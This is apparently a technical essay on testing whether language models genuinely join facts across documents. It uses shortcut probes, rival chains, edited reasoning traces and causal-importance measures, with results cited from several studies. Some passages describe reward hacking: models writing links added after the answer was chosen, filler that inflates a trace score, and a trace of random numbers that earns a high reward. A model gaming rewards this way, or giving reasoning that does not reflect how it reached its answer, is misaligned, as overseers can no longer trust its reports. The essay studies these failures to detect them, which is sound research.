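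On HotpotQA, the 2019 language model XLNet scored 71.9 F1, and by the probe's estimate, all but 17.5 of those points came from disconnected reasoning. A much simpler model got about as many points from combining information across documents, so most of XLNet's improvement over it came from better shortcuts. Disconnected reasoning worked even better for listing the supporting documents. After training on the split documents, XLNet reached 91.2 F1 on these lists when the probe combined the ones from its two runs. A model could therefore also earn a reward for citing the right documents without connecting them.

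In *Counterfactual Multihop QA*, Guo, Gong and Lai (2022) tried to train this behaviour out of four models. Probe scores for answers fell from 47.5 to 45.5 for BERT and from 47.0 to 41.1 for HGN, a graph-based model, but rose from 44.5 to 48.3 for DFGN, another graph-based model. They point out that a model can identify a supporting document without reading it, by ruling out the others.

Larger language models took similar shortcuts. Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024) found in *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* that Llama-2-13B scored 68.7 F1 on HotpotQA questions and still scored 44.2 on the probe questions, which lacked the bridging paragraph. *FactCG* (2025) adapts the idea to models that check claims against a document, by deleting one sentence from each set of evidence. The removal results in *REALHOP* are the closest equivalent for 2026 models.

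A model that remembers who designed a real bridge can combine that fact with D4 without seeing D1, and the probe will count this as cheating, as Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge. A low probe score shows that the model did better when it had both documents, but not that its inference was sound. The probe also needs adapting for a model that writes a reasoning trace, because the model may not provide a usable confidence score. The developer can instead sample 16 answers and use the share that agree as the confidence score.

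### Replacing the final fact or the bridge

Changing the final fact, such as Maren's birthplace in D4, mainly tests whether the model is answering from memory. Like edits to the training documents, this change doesn't catch a model that guesses by type, so passing the test shows only that the answer came from the prompt.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *CofCA*, replaced names and other key details in Wikipedia passages, then translated the passages into Chinese and back to change their wording. On passages from HotpotQA, the F1 scores were:

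| Model | Original | Details replaced | Details replaced and reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 78.6 | 70.5 | 67.3 |
| o1-preview | 86.9 | 78.4 | 74.7 |

They attribute the drop to models relying on memory. But the facts were already new after the first edit, so the further loss of 3 to 4 points probably has another cause, such as clumsier text. The first edit may have damaged the text too, and the edited passages seem to have come with new questions, which may have been harder. Newer models lose less accuracy. In Tao and colleagues' 73-question experiment, inventing names and splitting facts lowered the accuracy of the three 2026 models by only 1.9 points.

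A stronger test is to swap the designers, so that Per Aslund designed the Harrow Bridge and Ilse Maren designed the Harrow Tunnel, and leave D4 and D5 unchanged. A model that joins the facts should now answer "Grenna". Both towns are still in the prompt with the same words around them, so a model that uses only the birthplaces should give the same answer as before.

Edits can create a new shortcut, because edited text often looks odd. In *ChainCheck*, Han, Kang and colleagues (2026) studied this in systems that judge whether a set of documents is enough to answer a question. They made two edited versions of each set. One renamed the bridge entity in both documents, which keeps the chain intact, and the other renamed it only in the later document, which breaks the chain.

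A program that measured only how predictable each passage was, without using the chain, ranked the original above the broken version in 99.7% of 2,214 HotpotQA pairs. On another HotpotQA set, five of the six trained systems reacted more strongly to the harmless edit than to the broken chain.

Removing a document also creates surface differences that a model can detect. On MuSiQue, a classifier that used only surface features such as length and word overlap ranked the complete set above the one with a missing step 92.2% of the time, compared with 56.8% when the bridge entity was renamed instead. A model that declines to answer without D1 may therefore have detected only that nothing mentions the bridge entity.

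The designer swap avoids much of this problem, because a model can't produce "Grenna" just by noticing an edit. The developer should still include a harmless edit, such as renaming Maren everywhere, which should leave the answer unchanged. A model could also pass by matching the spelling of a name. In Han and colleagues' work, a program that only compared the bridge entity's name with an article title got the maximum score on a stricter version of their test. For a simple bridge question, joining mostly consists of matching names. The developer could test for more than that by using Maren's married name in D4 and connecting the two names in another sentence of the same document.

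### Adding a rival chain

Bhuiya and colleagues built rival chains of facts for HotpotQA questions by changing one detail. One question asks how many people can sit in the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs played their home games. They changed "home" to "playoff" and had GPT-4 write two paragraphs, one naming a fictional arena for the playoff games and the other giving its capacity. A model that joins the right facts should ignore this chain, but one that just looks for an arena's capacity will find two and may pick the wrong one.

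GPT-3.5's F1 fell from 77.2 to 52.7 across all the rival-chain questions. On 250 of them, GPT-4's F1 fell from 87.1 to 79.9 with two fake paragraphs, and from 91.1 to 77.0 with four. An older kind of distractor, which shared words with the question but formed no chain, had no such effect on Llama-2-70B, which scored 53.9 without it and 54.6 with it. A model can therefore pass a distractor test because the distractors are too easy.

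The connection between the fake paragraphs explains only part of the drop in scores. Llama-2-70B lost 15.6 points when the paragraphs formed a chain and 12.8 when they came from different fake questions. GPT-3.5 lost slightly more when they came from different questions. Some of the questions may also have confused anyone. Five people, who saw only the relevant sentences and chose from four or five options, averaged 70.6% on 49 of them. Bhuiya and colleagues conclude that the fake text doesn't affect people, but they didn't test the same people without it.

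These chains are much less of a problem for newer models. In the removal table, the three 2026 models answered 87.8% of a sample correctly with the rival chains present. Tao and colleagues' own rival chains are harder because they offer an alternative at every step, based on a similar relation that doesn't fit the question, such as a nephew instead of a son. In the 73-question experiment, adding them lowered average accuracy from 58.8% to 19.5% for six earlier models and from 93.0% to 82.8% for the 2026 models. Over all 790 questions, 64% to 70% of the 2026 models' wrong answers exactly matched the end of a rival chain.

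A pass shows that the model can distinguish the right chain from these particular rivals. It might do this by matching the word "home" in one document and choosing the rest by type, so every step needs its own rival. A model that has memorized the answer will pass whatever the rivals are, so the test works best with invented names.

### Shuffling the documents

The answer to the Harrow Bridge question doesn't depend on the order of the documents, so a model that joins the facts should give the same answer in any order, while one that picks the first town mentioned will change its answer when a different town comes first. The developer can try five random orders for each question, plus one with D4 ahead of D1, so that the birthplace appears before the information that identifies whose birthplace is needed.

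Some answers will change even when the prompt doesn't, so the developer should also rerun the original order several times for comparison. Han and colleagues found that their judges' scores depended even on batch layout (how the software grouped inputs for processing), so it is safest to keep the grouping the same throughout. Passing this test rules out very little besides a preference for certain positions, because a model can remember the answer, or pick the longest document that mentions a town, whatever order the documents are in.

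### Asking the single-hop questions

The developer can also ask the model "Who designed the Harrow Bridge?" and "In which town was Ilse Maren born?" separately, with the same documents in the prompt. A model that joins the facts should get both right whenever it gets the full question right. If it misses a step but still answers the full question, it may have used a shortcut. If it gets both steps right but not the full question, it can read the facts but failed to join them. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews research on this failure, known as the compositionality gap. It includes evidence that a model can identify the bridge entity internally without using it in later layers.

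The table combines Bhuiya and colleagues' results for Llama-2-13B on HotpotQA with Wu and colleagues' results on their edited passages. In the remaining cases, the model answered both the full question and at least one step incorrectly.

| | Llama-2-13B | GPT-4 | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full question and both steps right | 41.4% | 36.3% | 45.2% |
| Full question right, at least one step wrong | 10.7% | 8.0% | 8.9% |
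| Both steps right, full question wrong | 25.0% | 12.3% | 9.8% |

All three models got at least one step wrong in 16% to 21% of the questions they answered correctly. This probably overestimates shortcuts for GPT-4 and o1-preview, because exact-match scoring would mark "Messi" wrong if the answer key has "Lionel Messi". All three models are also old now.

This check is more useful for diagnosing failures than for proving success. The second question names the bridge entity, so the model never has to find it and use it. A model can answer both single-hop questions correctly and still guess on the full question.

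### Two models with the same accuracy

Suppose models A and B each answer 280 of 400 two-step questions correctly. The names are invented, and each prompt contains five plausible towns. However, the program that wrote the documents usually made the right final document slightly longer than the competing ones, and model B has learned to look for the longest one. In the invented results below, D1 and D4 are the first and second documents needed for each question.

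| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All documents | 70% | 70% |
| Irrelevant document removed | 70% | 69% |
| D1 removed | 24% | 58% |
| D4 removed | 0% | 0% |
| Designers swapped, new answer correct | 65% | 23% |

Model B loses 12 points without D1, while model A loses 46. To turn this into the share of answers that depend on both documents, let b be the number of questions that the model gets right with all the documents but wrong under both removals. Let c be the number it gets wrong with all the documents but right under at least one removal. If n is the number of questions and g is the chance of guessing correctly when D1 is missing, then:

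share = (b − c) / (n × (1 − g))

Dividing by 1 − g corrects for joined answers that stay correct by luck after D1 is removed. There are five towns, so g is 0.2. Subtracting c corrects for questions where the model was already guessing before D1 was removed, since some of those guesses will change from right to wrong and about as many from wrong to right.

| | b | c | Share of all questions | 95% confidence interval | Share of correct answers |
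|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 208 | 24 | 184 / 320 = 57.5% | 50% to 65% | 82% |
| Model B | 72 | 24 | 48 / 320 = 15.0% | 9% to 21% | 21% |

The intervals are the share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors:

standard error = √[(b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²] / (√n × (1 − g))

This gives 3.8 points for model A and 3.0 for model B. The last column divides the share by the model's accuracy of 70%. BNR would make the models look more alike, at 87% and 63%, because removing D4 makes both fail.

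The formula assumes that the questions are independent. If some share documents, the developer should instead use a bootstrap, repeatedly drawing groups of related questions at random and recalculating the share each time. When comparing two models, the developer should keep both models' results for the same question together in each draw, including the results after documents are removed. Tao and colleagues did this with whole questions, using 10,000 draws.

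The result also depends on g. If model A could guess correctly 30% of the time, its share would be 66%, and with no correction it would be 46%. The developer should ask for a best guess in every condition. A model that is free to decline will guess less often after a removal, which makes the correction too large. The developer can use a separate run to measure how often the model declines when it should.

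If the program writes all the birthplace documents first and then chooses the right chain at random, g is one in five by design and length no longer helps a model guess the answer. On such questions, model A would score about 66% and model B about 32%, so the difference would show up in ordinary accuracy.

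## Testing whether the written link carries the inference

A model can depend on both documents and still write a link that played no part in its answer. It might connect D1 with D4 while reading the prompt, choose Tolvik, and then write "Therefore, the designer was born in Tolvik" because training rewarded sentences like that. It would pass the document tests, since removing D1 or swapping the designers would change its answer. But it would have added the link after choosing the answer, as a model can do with a correct citation.

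Developers who reward links need to check for this, because the reward may change only the writing.

### Editing the trace

To test this, the developer keeps the documents unchanged, edits the trace from response 2, and makes the model answer immediately after the edited text. Most of the edits remove the trace's last sentence because it states the answer, which the model could otherwise copy.

The table shows what three kinds of model would answer. The first makes the join by writing it out, and the second makes it while reading the documents. The third also makes it without writing it out, but needs the extra processing that comes with generating more tokens, whatever their content.

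| Edit | Joins in writing | Joins while reading | Needs extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the whole trace | Guesses a town | Tolvik | Guesses a town |
| Stop after the sentence about D1 | Tolvik | Tolvik | Perhaps Tolvik |
| Delete only "Therefore" | Tolvik | Tolvik | Tolvik |
| Change "Ilse Maren" to "Per Aslund" in the first sentence and stop there | Grenna | Tolvik | Perhaps Tolvik |
| Replace the trace with fluent filler of the same length | Guesses a town | Tolvik | Tolvik |

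The filler could be "Having reviewed the documents, we can connect the relevant facts, which means that the answer is now clear." If the model still answers "Tolvik", the content of the link wasn't necessary. If it also answers "Tolvik" with no trace, the extra tokens weren't necessary either.

Deleting "Therefore" tests whether the answer depends on the word, which is different from testing whether it depends on the inference. All three models should give the same answer without it. If the answer changes, the model has probably learned to treat the word as a cue for what comes next. *State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes reasoning tokens, which carry the state of a computation from one step to the next, from reasoning text, which is the same tokens as a person would read them. "Therefore" could affect the computation without playing the role an English reader would expect.

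Changing the bridge entity is the most informative edit because it makes the trace contradict the documents. If the answer stays the same after one of the other edits, that shows only that the model didn't need the written link. It might still use the link when it is there and go back to the documents when it isn't. With "Per Aslund" in the trace, a model that relies on what it wrote should answer "Grenna".

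An answer of "Tolvik" is harder to interpret, because a careful model might correct the mistake. The developer can find out by letting the model continue writing. If it writes that D1 actually names Maren, it is checking its work. If it writes that Aslund was born in Grenna and then answers "Tolvik", the answer does not depend on the trace.

A model may also react to an edited trace because it would never have written that text itself. An edit that preserves the meaning, such as rewording the sentence about D1, gives a baseline for this effect. The developer should run all the edits on a few hundred questions and record the probability of each answer, since a single sampled answer can change by chance.

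### Two measures of a trace

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, turned the first kind of edit into a score called Causal Importance of Reasoning, or CIR. The program cuts the trace after each token and makes the model answer early. Let p(k) be the probability that the model gives its eventual answer after the first k tokens, and T the length of the full trace. Then:

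CIR = (1/T) Σₖ JS(p(k), p(T))

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. For two yes/no probabilities p and q, it is

JS(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − (H(p) + H(q))/2

where H is the entropy of a yes/no outcome. With base-2 logarithms, JS runs from 0 to 1. If the model is as sure of its answer at the start as at the end, CIR is zero.

Their other measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning, or SR, tests whether someone else could follow the trace. A program first deletes the answer wherever it appears, turning the trace t into t′. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, then follows t′ to an answer, once with the question q and once without it:

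SR = 1 if answer(q, t′) = answer(t′), and 0 otherwise

Read literally, this would give a useless trace full marks if GPT-4o-mini returned "no answer found" both times. Yu and colleagues report near-zero scores for vague traces, so their program presumably counts that output as a failure.

CIR can be misleading for short traces. Suppose the Harrow Bridge trace is 30 tokens long, and the probability of "Tolvik" is 0.5 for the first six tokens, until the model names Ilse Maren, and 0.99 from then on. JS(0.5, 0.99) is 0.28, so CIR is 6 × 0.28 / 30, or about 0.06. The written bridge entity settled the answer, but it came early, so most cuts made no difference. If the model writes 30 tokens of filler first, CIR rises to 36 × 0.28 / 60, or about 0.17, even though the inference is the same and the filler makes the trace worse.

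SR has a more basic problem with document questions. Deleting "Tolvik" from the Harrow Bridge trace removes it from the second premise as well as the conclusion, so nobody could recover the answer even though the link is good. Giving GPT-4o-mini the documents wouldn't help, because it could then answer without the trace. The judge described earlier, which is given only the premises and the conclusion, is better suited to testing the link.

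### What outcome rewards did to the traces

Yu and colleagues used GRPO with an outcome reward to train Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks, in a separate run for each task. The tasks came from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles such as small sudokus, matrix rotations and letter counting. None involved retrieved documents.

Training lowered CIR on 19 tasks and SR on 17, a little under half in each case, so rewarding answers appears to have had no consistent effect on either measure. Tasks that had useful traces before training tended to have them afterward. By the end, 18 tasks had a CIR below 0.1, which Yu and colleagues take as a sign that the model's answer was effectively fixed before it started writing.

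The Harrow Bridge calculation shows that a low CIR doesn't always mean the trace was unnecessary. The researchers also checked this more directly by training the model again on the same tasks, this time making it answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the model that wrote traces scored 5.3 percentage points lower on average than the one that didn't, so the traces on those tasks do seem to have been unnecessary. On the other tasks, the model that wrote traces scored 18 points higher.

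Some traces also contained no inference. One task gives a few facts about a family and asks how Lucas is related to James. The trained model wrote, "Lucas is the father of James. Therefore, Lucas is James' father." The answer is right, but the conclusion only restates the premise. The trace would still earn full marks under a phrase reward. A model trained with a version of GRPO that skips the division by the standard deviation produced the same trace. On a number puzzle, a trained Llama model ended up writing only "reasoning process here", copied from the prompt's formatting instructions.

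Traces did become more important on some tasks, but CIR and SR rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51, SR from 0.23 to 0.42, and accuracy from 11% to 56%. A likely reason is that the model couldn't solve these problems without working them out in writing.

A trace can matter to the answer and still be wrong. In the MATH example that Yu and colleagues give, the trained model has to find the area of a region that is a square with diagonals of length 3, so its area is 4.5. The trace instead describes a triangle with the wrong corners, whose area is also 4.5. An answer check would pass this trace, and SR might too, because a reader who follows the steps arrives at 4.5.

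### Teaching or rewarding better traces

Yu and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to fine-tune the model on a few worked traces from a stronger model, o3-mini, before reinforcement learning. They did this for eight of the puzzles on which both measures had ended near zero. The fine-tuning covered only the traces, not the final answers. These are the approximate values at the end of the reinforcement learning that followed:

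| Worked traces | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Two or eight examples had a surprisingly large effect. Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without worked traces and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets. But the traces also show how to solve the puzzles, so the accuracy gain doesn't prove that more important traces lead to better answers.

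The second remedy was to add one of the measures to the reward, using

reward = outcome + α × SR  or  reward = outcome + β × CIR

They measured CIR at about ten points in each trace instead of at every token to save computing time. Reward weights of 1 worked best. Either reward generally raised both measures, while final accuracy stayed about the same as with the outcome reward alone. Three more runs with a CIR weight of 0.8 gave the same result for accuracy. On tasks where the model started near zero, neither reward reliably helped it find the answer.

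The model could raise SR by restating the question in its trace, so Yu and colleagues also scored the traces with a stricter version of SR that deletes paraphrases of the question. The gains persisted under this version.

They didn't run a similar check for CIR, and one of their examples suggests that it needs one. The puzzle asks how many swaps would make a string of 0s and 1s alternate. After training with the CIR reward, the model wrote out two lists of about 20 apparently random numbers and concluded that the answer was 557. A string of that length would need far fewer swaps. But a number with no basis in the reasoning is impossible to predict from the first half of the trace, so a trace like this could easily earn a high CIR.

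The weights are also a concern, because with a weight of 1, a wrong answer with a sufficient trace gets the same reward as a right answer with an insufficient one. A developer who uses either measure as a reward should give it only for correct answers whose link a judge has accepted. For most developers, CIR would be more useful as a measurement on held-out questions than as a reward.

### Training on traces that make no sense

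If a trace helps a model because of its content, training the model on nonsense traces should hurt it. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Semantics* by training small transformers from scratch to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid. Each training maze came with a trace of how A*, a standard search algorithm, had explored it. For comparison, they shuffled the traces among the mazes, so that each maze kept its own correct path but had a trace from a different maze.

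The table shows how often the models found a valid path. Each model trained on 500,000 mazes.

| Training traces | Loop-free mazes | Cave-like mazes, after training on loop-free ones | Random-wall mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 0.1% | – |
| Correct | 79.9% | 0.0% | 56.2% |
| Swapped | 83.3% | 11.7% | 89.1% |

The models trained on swapped traces did at least as well as those trained on correct ones, and sometimes far better. None of their correct paths came with a valid trace, so the models can't have found those paths through the written search. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that a trace may work like an addition to the prompt that makes the right answer more likely, whether or not it means anything to a person.

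They then trained the models further with GRPO and an outcome reward. For the model trained on correct traces of random-wall mazes, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. On loop-free mazes, the equivalent model's accuracy rose from 79.9% to 89.6%, and the share with a valid trace rose from 97.1% to 98.2%. Outcome rewards can therefore make valid traces less common, though they don't always. The validity test is strict, since one illegal step invalidates a trace that may run to thousands of tokens.

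The same research group ran a similar test on question answering, which is closer to retrieval. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) fine-tuned models on three sets of questions about supplied text. Each trace named the type of question and quoted the relevant facts. In the incorrect traces, the question type and the facts were wrong, but the final answer was still right.

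| Questions and model | Answers only | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| CoTemp, Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| CoTemp, Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| MARCO, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| MARCO, Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| bAbI, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| bAbI, Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

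CoTemp is the most relevant of the three because its questions require comparing dated facts. One asks where else Morus Hasratyan worked while at Haigazian University. After training on incorrect traces, Llama-3.2-1B quoted a fact about a Royal Air Force college in 1959 and then correctly answered "History Museum of Armenia".

These results are much less dramatic than the maze results. Correct traces beat incorrect ones in four of the seven comparisons, and training on answers alone beat correct traces in five. These models probably didn't need a trace for most of the questions, so its content made little difference.

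Bhambri and colleagues also asked 100 people to rate different kinds of trace for CoTemp questions. People found the short, correct traces the easiest to follow and the long traces from DeepSeek R1 the hardest. Yet most of the models were most accurate when trained on the R1 traces. Training a model to write links that readers can follow may therefore require a separate objective from answer accuracy.

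### When order matters more than content

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) made smaller changes to reasoning traces in mathematics. They repeatedly fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 long solutions from another model, altering the solutions differently each time. The table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks.

| Training traces | Accuracy |
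|---|---|
| No training | 56.7% |
| Unaltered | 66.3% |
| Reasoning keywords removed | 63.0% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| Steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| Steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

The keywords were mostly words such as "wait", "but" and "alternatively". Removing all of them lowered the score by 3.3 points, but removing only a fifth lowered it by 4.0, so differences this small may be noise. Shuffling the steps without changing their wording eliminated the whole benefit of training.

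A model trained with two-thirds of the steps deleted used reasoning keywords 45 times as often as the untrained model but scored lower, at 53.5%. After training on shuffled steps, over 92% of responses began with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider.

Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters and that the content of each step has little effect. The claim about content is too strong, because accuracy collapsed when every digit was random. A safer conclusion is that the model can learn from traces with many local mistakes, as long as each step still follows from the last.

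Two differences may explain why irrelevant traces did no harm in the mazes. Valmeekam and colleagues swapped whole traces, which remained coherent, while Li and colleagues mixed steps from different problems within one trace. Also, Qwen had already learned to use its working and the maze models had not, so incoherent working could lower Qwen's accuracy without affecting theirs. In a further maze experiment, swapping only some of the traces lowered accuracy, which recovered as the share of swapped traces grew. Perhaps a model can learn either to use its trace or to ignore it, and does worst when the training traces don't consistently favour either.

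### What this means for phrase rewards

Training with a phrase reward may raise accuracy for reasons unrelated to what the phrases mean, since the maze models improved greatly even with traces that contained no relevant information. A developer therefore needs a control run that rewards neutral phrases of similar length, such as "in the documents provided". If accuracy rises as much in that run, the meaning of the connectives did not contribute to the gain. Lv and colleagues ran no such control for their phrase-only training.

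The keyword results support the same conclusion. Li and colleagues kept most of the benefit when they removed the keywords, and increasing the number of keywords gave no benefit. But their keywords mostly signal a change of direction, so the results might not hold for "therefore".

A defender of phrase rewards could best reply that these experiments show only that a model can do without a meaningful trace. The maze models had no reason to rely on swapped traces, so it isn't surprising that they learned not to. Most of the experiments also trained models to imitate traces written by something else, whereas a reward selects among traces that the model wrote itself. When a task is too hard to do silently, the model has to do some of the work in its written steps, which fits the rise in CIR on hard mathematics. On such tasks, a reward for "therefore" could help by prompting the model to state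 an intermediate conclusion that it then uses.

This argument is reasonable for long chains, because a four-hop question has three intermediate results to keep track of and writing them down may well help. The argument is weaker for questions like the one about the Harrow Bridge, which a capable model can probably answer without writing anything. On those questions, a phrase reward is most likely to produce links that the model doesn't use to reach its answer.

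### Joins made without words

A model can sometimes combine two facts without writing out the step that links them. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) looked for this in LLaMA-2 with prompts like "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The model had to recall both facts from memory, and the prompt doesn't name the bridge entity, Stevie Wonder.

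Yang and colleagues first measured how strongly the model represented the bridge entity internally. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each producing a list of numbers for every token. The model's last step normally turns the final layer's numbers into probabilities for the next token. Yang and colleagues applied that step to an earlier layer, at the end of the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'", and took the log-probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder". They call this the entity recall score.

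Changing the song from "Thriller" to "Superstition" raised the score for Stevie Wonder about 70% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Artificially increasing the score moved the model's prediction closer to the one it makes for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is" about 60% of the time. Both effects occurred in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% by chance.

That is modest evidence on average. Two unrelated effects with rates of 70% and 60% would coincide 42% of the time, so the combined figure adds little to the separate ones. But the results varied widely by topic. Up to 23% of the 52 question types showed evidence of the full two-step process more than 80% of the time. Larger models were better at the first step but no better at the second.

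In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) found that models identify the bridge entity in early layers and look up the second fact in later ones. They propose that if the first step finishes late, the second may fail because the remaining layers may no longer contain the fact it needs. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether models work through the hops in this order.

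A model can also reach the right answer here through a shortcut, so a right answer alone doesn't establish a silent join. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might correctly answer the United States just because the country often appears in text about her.

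A model answering from documents doesn't have to recall the facts, because they are in the prompt. Besides testing Llama2-7B, Guo and colleagues trained a tiny three-layer transformer on prompts containing five two-step chains. It had to output the end of the right chain without first writing a trace. Over about the first 400 training steps, it learned to guess among the five endpoints. Soon after step 800, its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%.

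The model was small enough for them to work out how it did this. Applied to the Harrow Bridge, the method would be:

1. The first layer attaches each fact's subject to its object, so that "Ilse Maren" carries a record of the Harrow Bridge and "Tolvik" carries a record of Ilse Maren.
2. The second layer starts from the question, looks for whatever carries a record of the Harrow Bridge, and retrieves "Ilse Maren".
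3. The third layer looks for whatever carries a record of Ilse Maren, and retrieves "Tolvik".

Here the model completed the whole join without writing a connective or any other words before the answer. In the earlier guessing phase, it ruled out the bridge entities because each appears as the object of one fact and the subject of another, while an endpoint appears only as an object. It then picked an endpoint at random, much as a model that guesses by type picks any town.

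The prompts were strings of symbols in which the first fact of each chain always came before the second, so real documents are considerably harder. Guo and colleagues argue that larger models learn the same method, because after a little fine-tuning on prompts with one rival chain, they could handle prompts with several. But a different method could produce the same behaviour.

These results mean that a model may have made the inference even if it didn't write a connective. A phrase reward may penalize a model that joined the facts correctly before it wrote anything.

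### What internal measurements can establish

A developer with access to a model's weights can look for a silent join directly. Suppose the recall score for Ilse Maren is high at the end of the question "In which town was the designer of the Harrow Bridge born?", before the model has written anything. This suggests that the model has already identified her as the bridge entity. But the score could also be high because her name is in the documents, so the developer should compare it with her score after a question about the Harrow Tunnel, where Per Aslund should score higher.

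A high score still doesn't show that the answer depends on the bridge entity. To test that, the developer would replace the model's internal representation of Maren with the one for Aslund and see whether the answer changes to "Grenna". If the answer consistently changes this way, and substituting an unrelated representation doesn't have the same effect, that is good evidence that the model joins the facts internally on these questions.

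A low score proves much less, because the entity recall score covers only the first token of a name at one position in the text, and the model may store the information elsewhere or in another form. Yang and colleagues expect the process to involve more layers and tokens than they measured, and say their figures may underestimate it.

Internal measurements also can't establish that the model used the written link to reach its answer. A model could identify Maren internally, write her name in the trace, and then find Tolvik using either the internal result or the written name. Only the edited trace, with Aslund's name in place of hers, can distinguish these cases. This is the better test to run first because it doesn't require access to the weights, only a way to make the model continue from text it didn't write.
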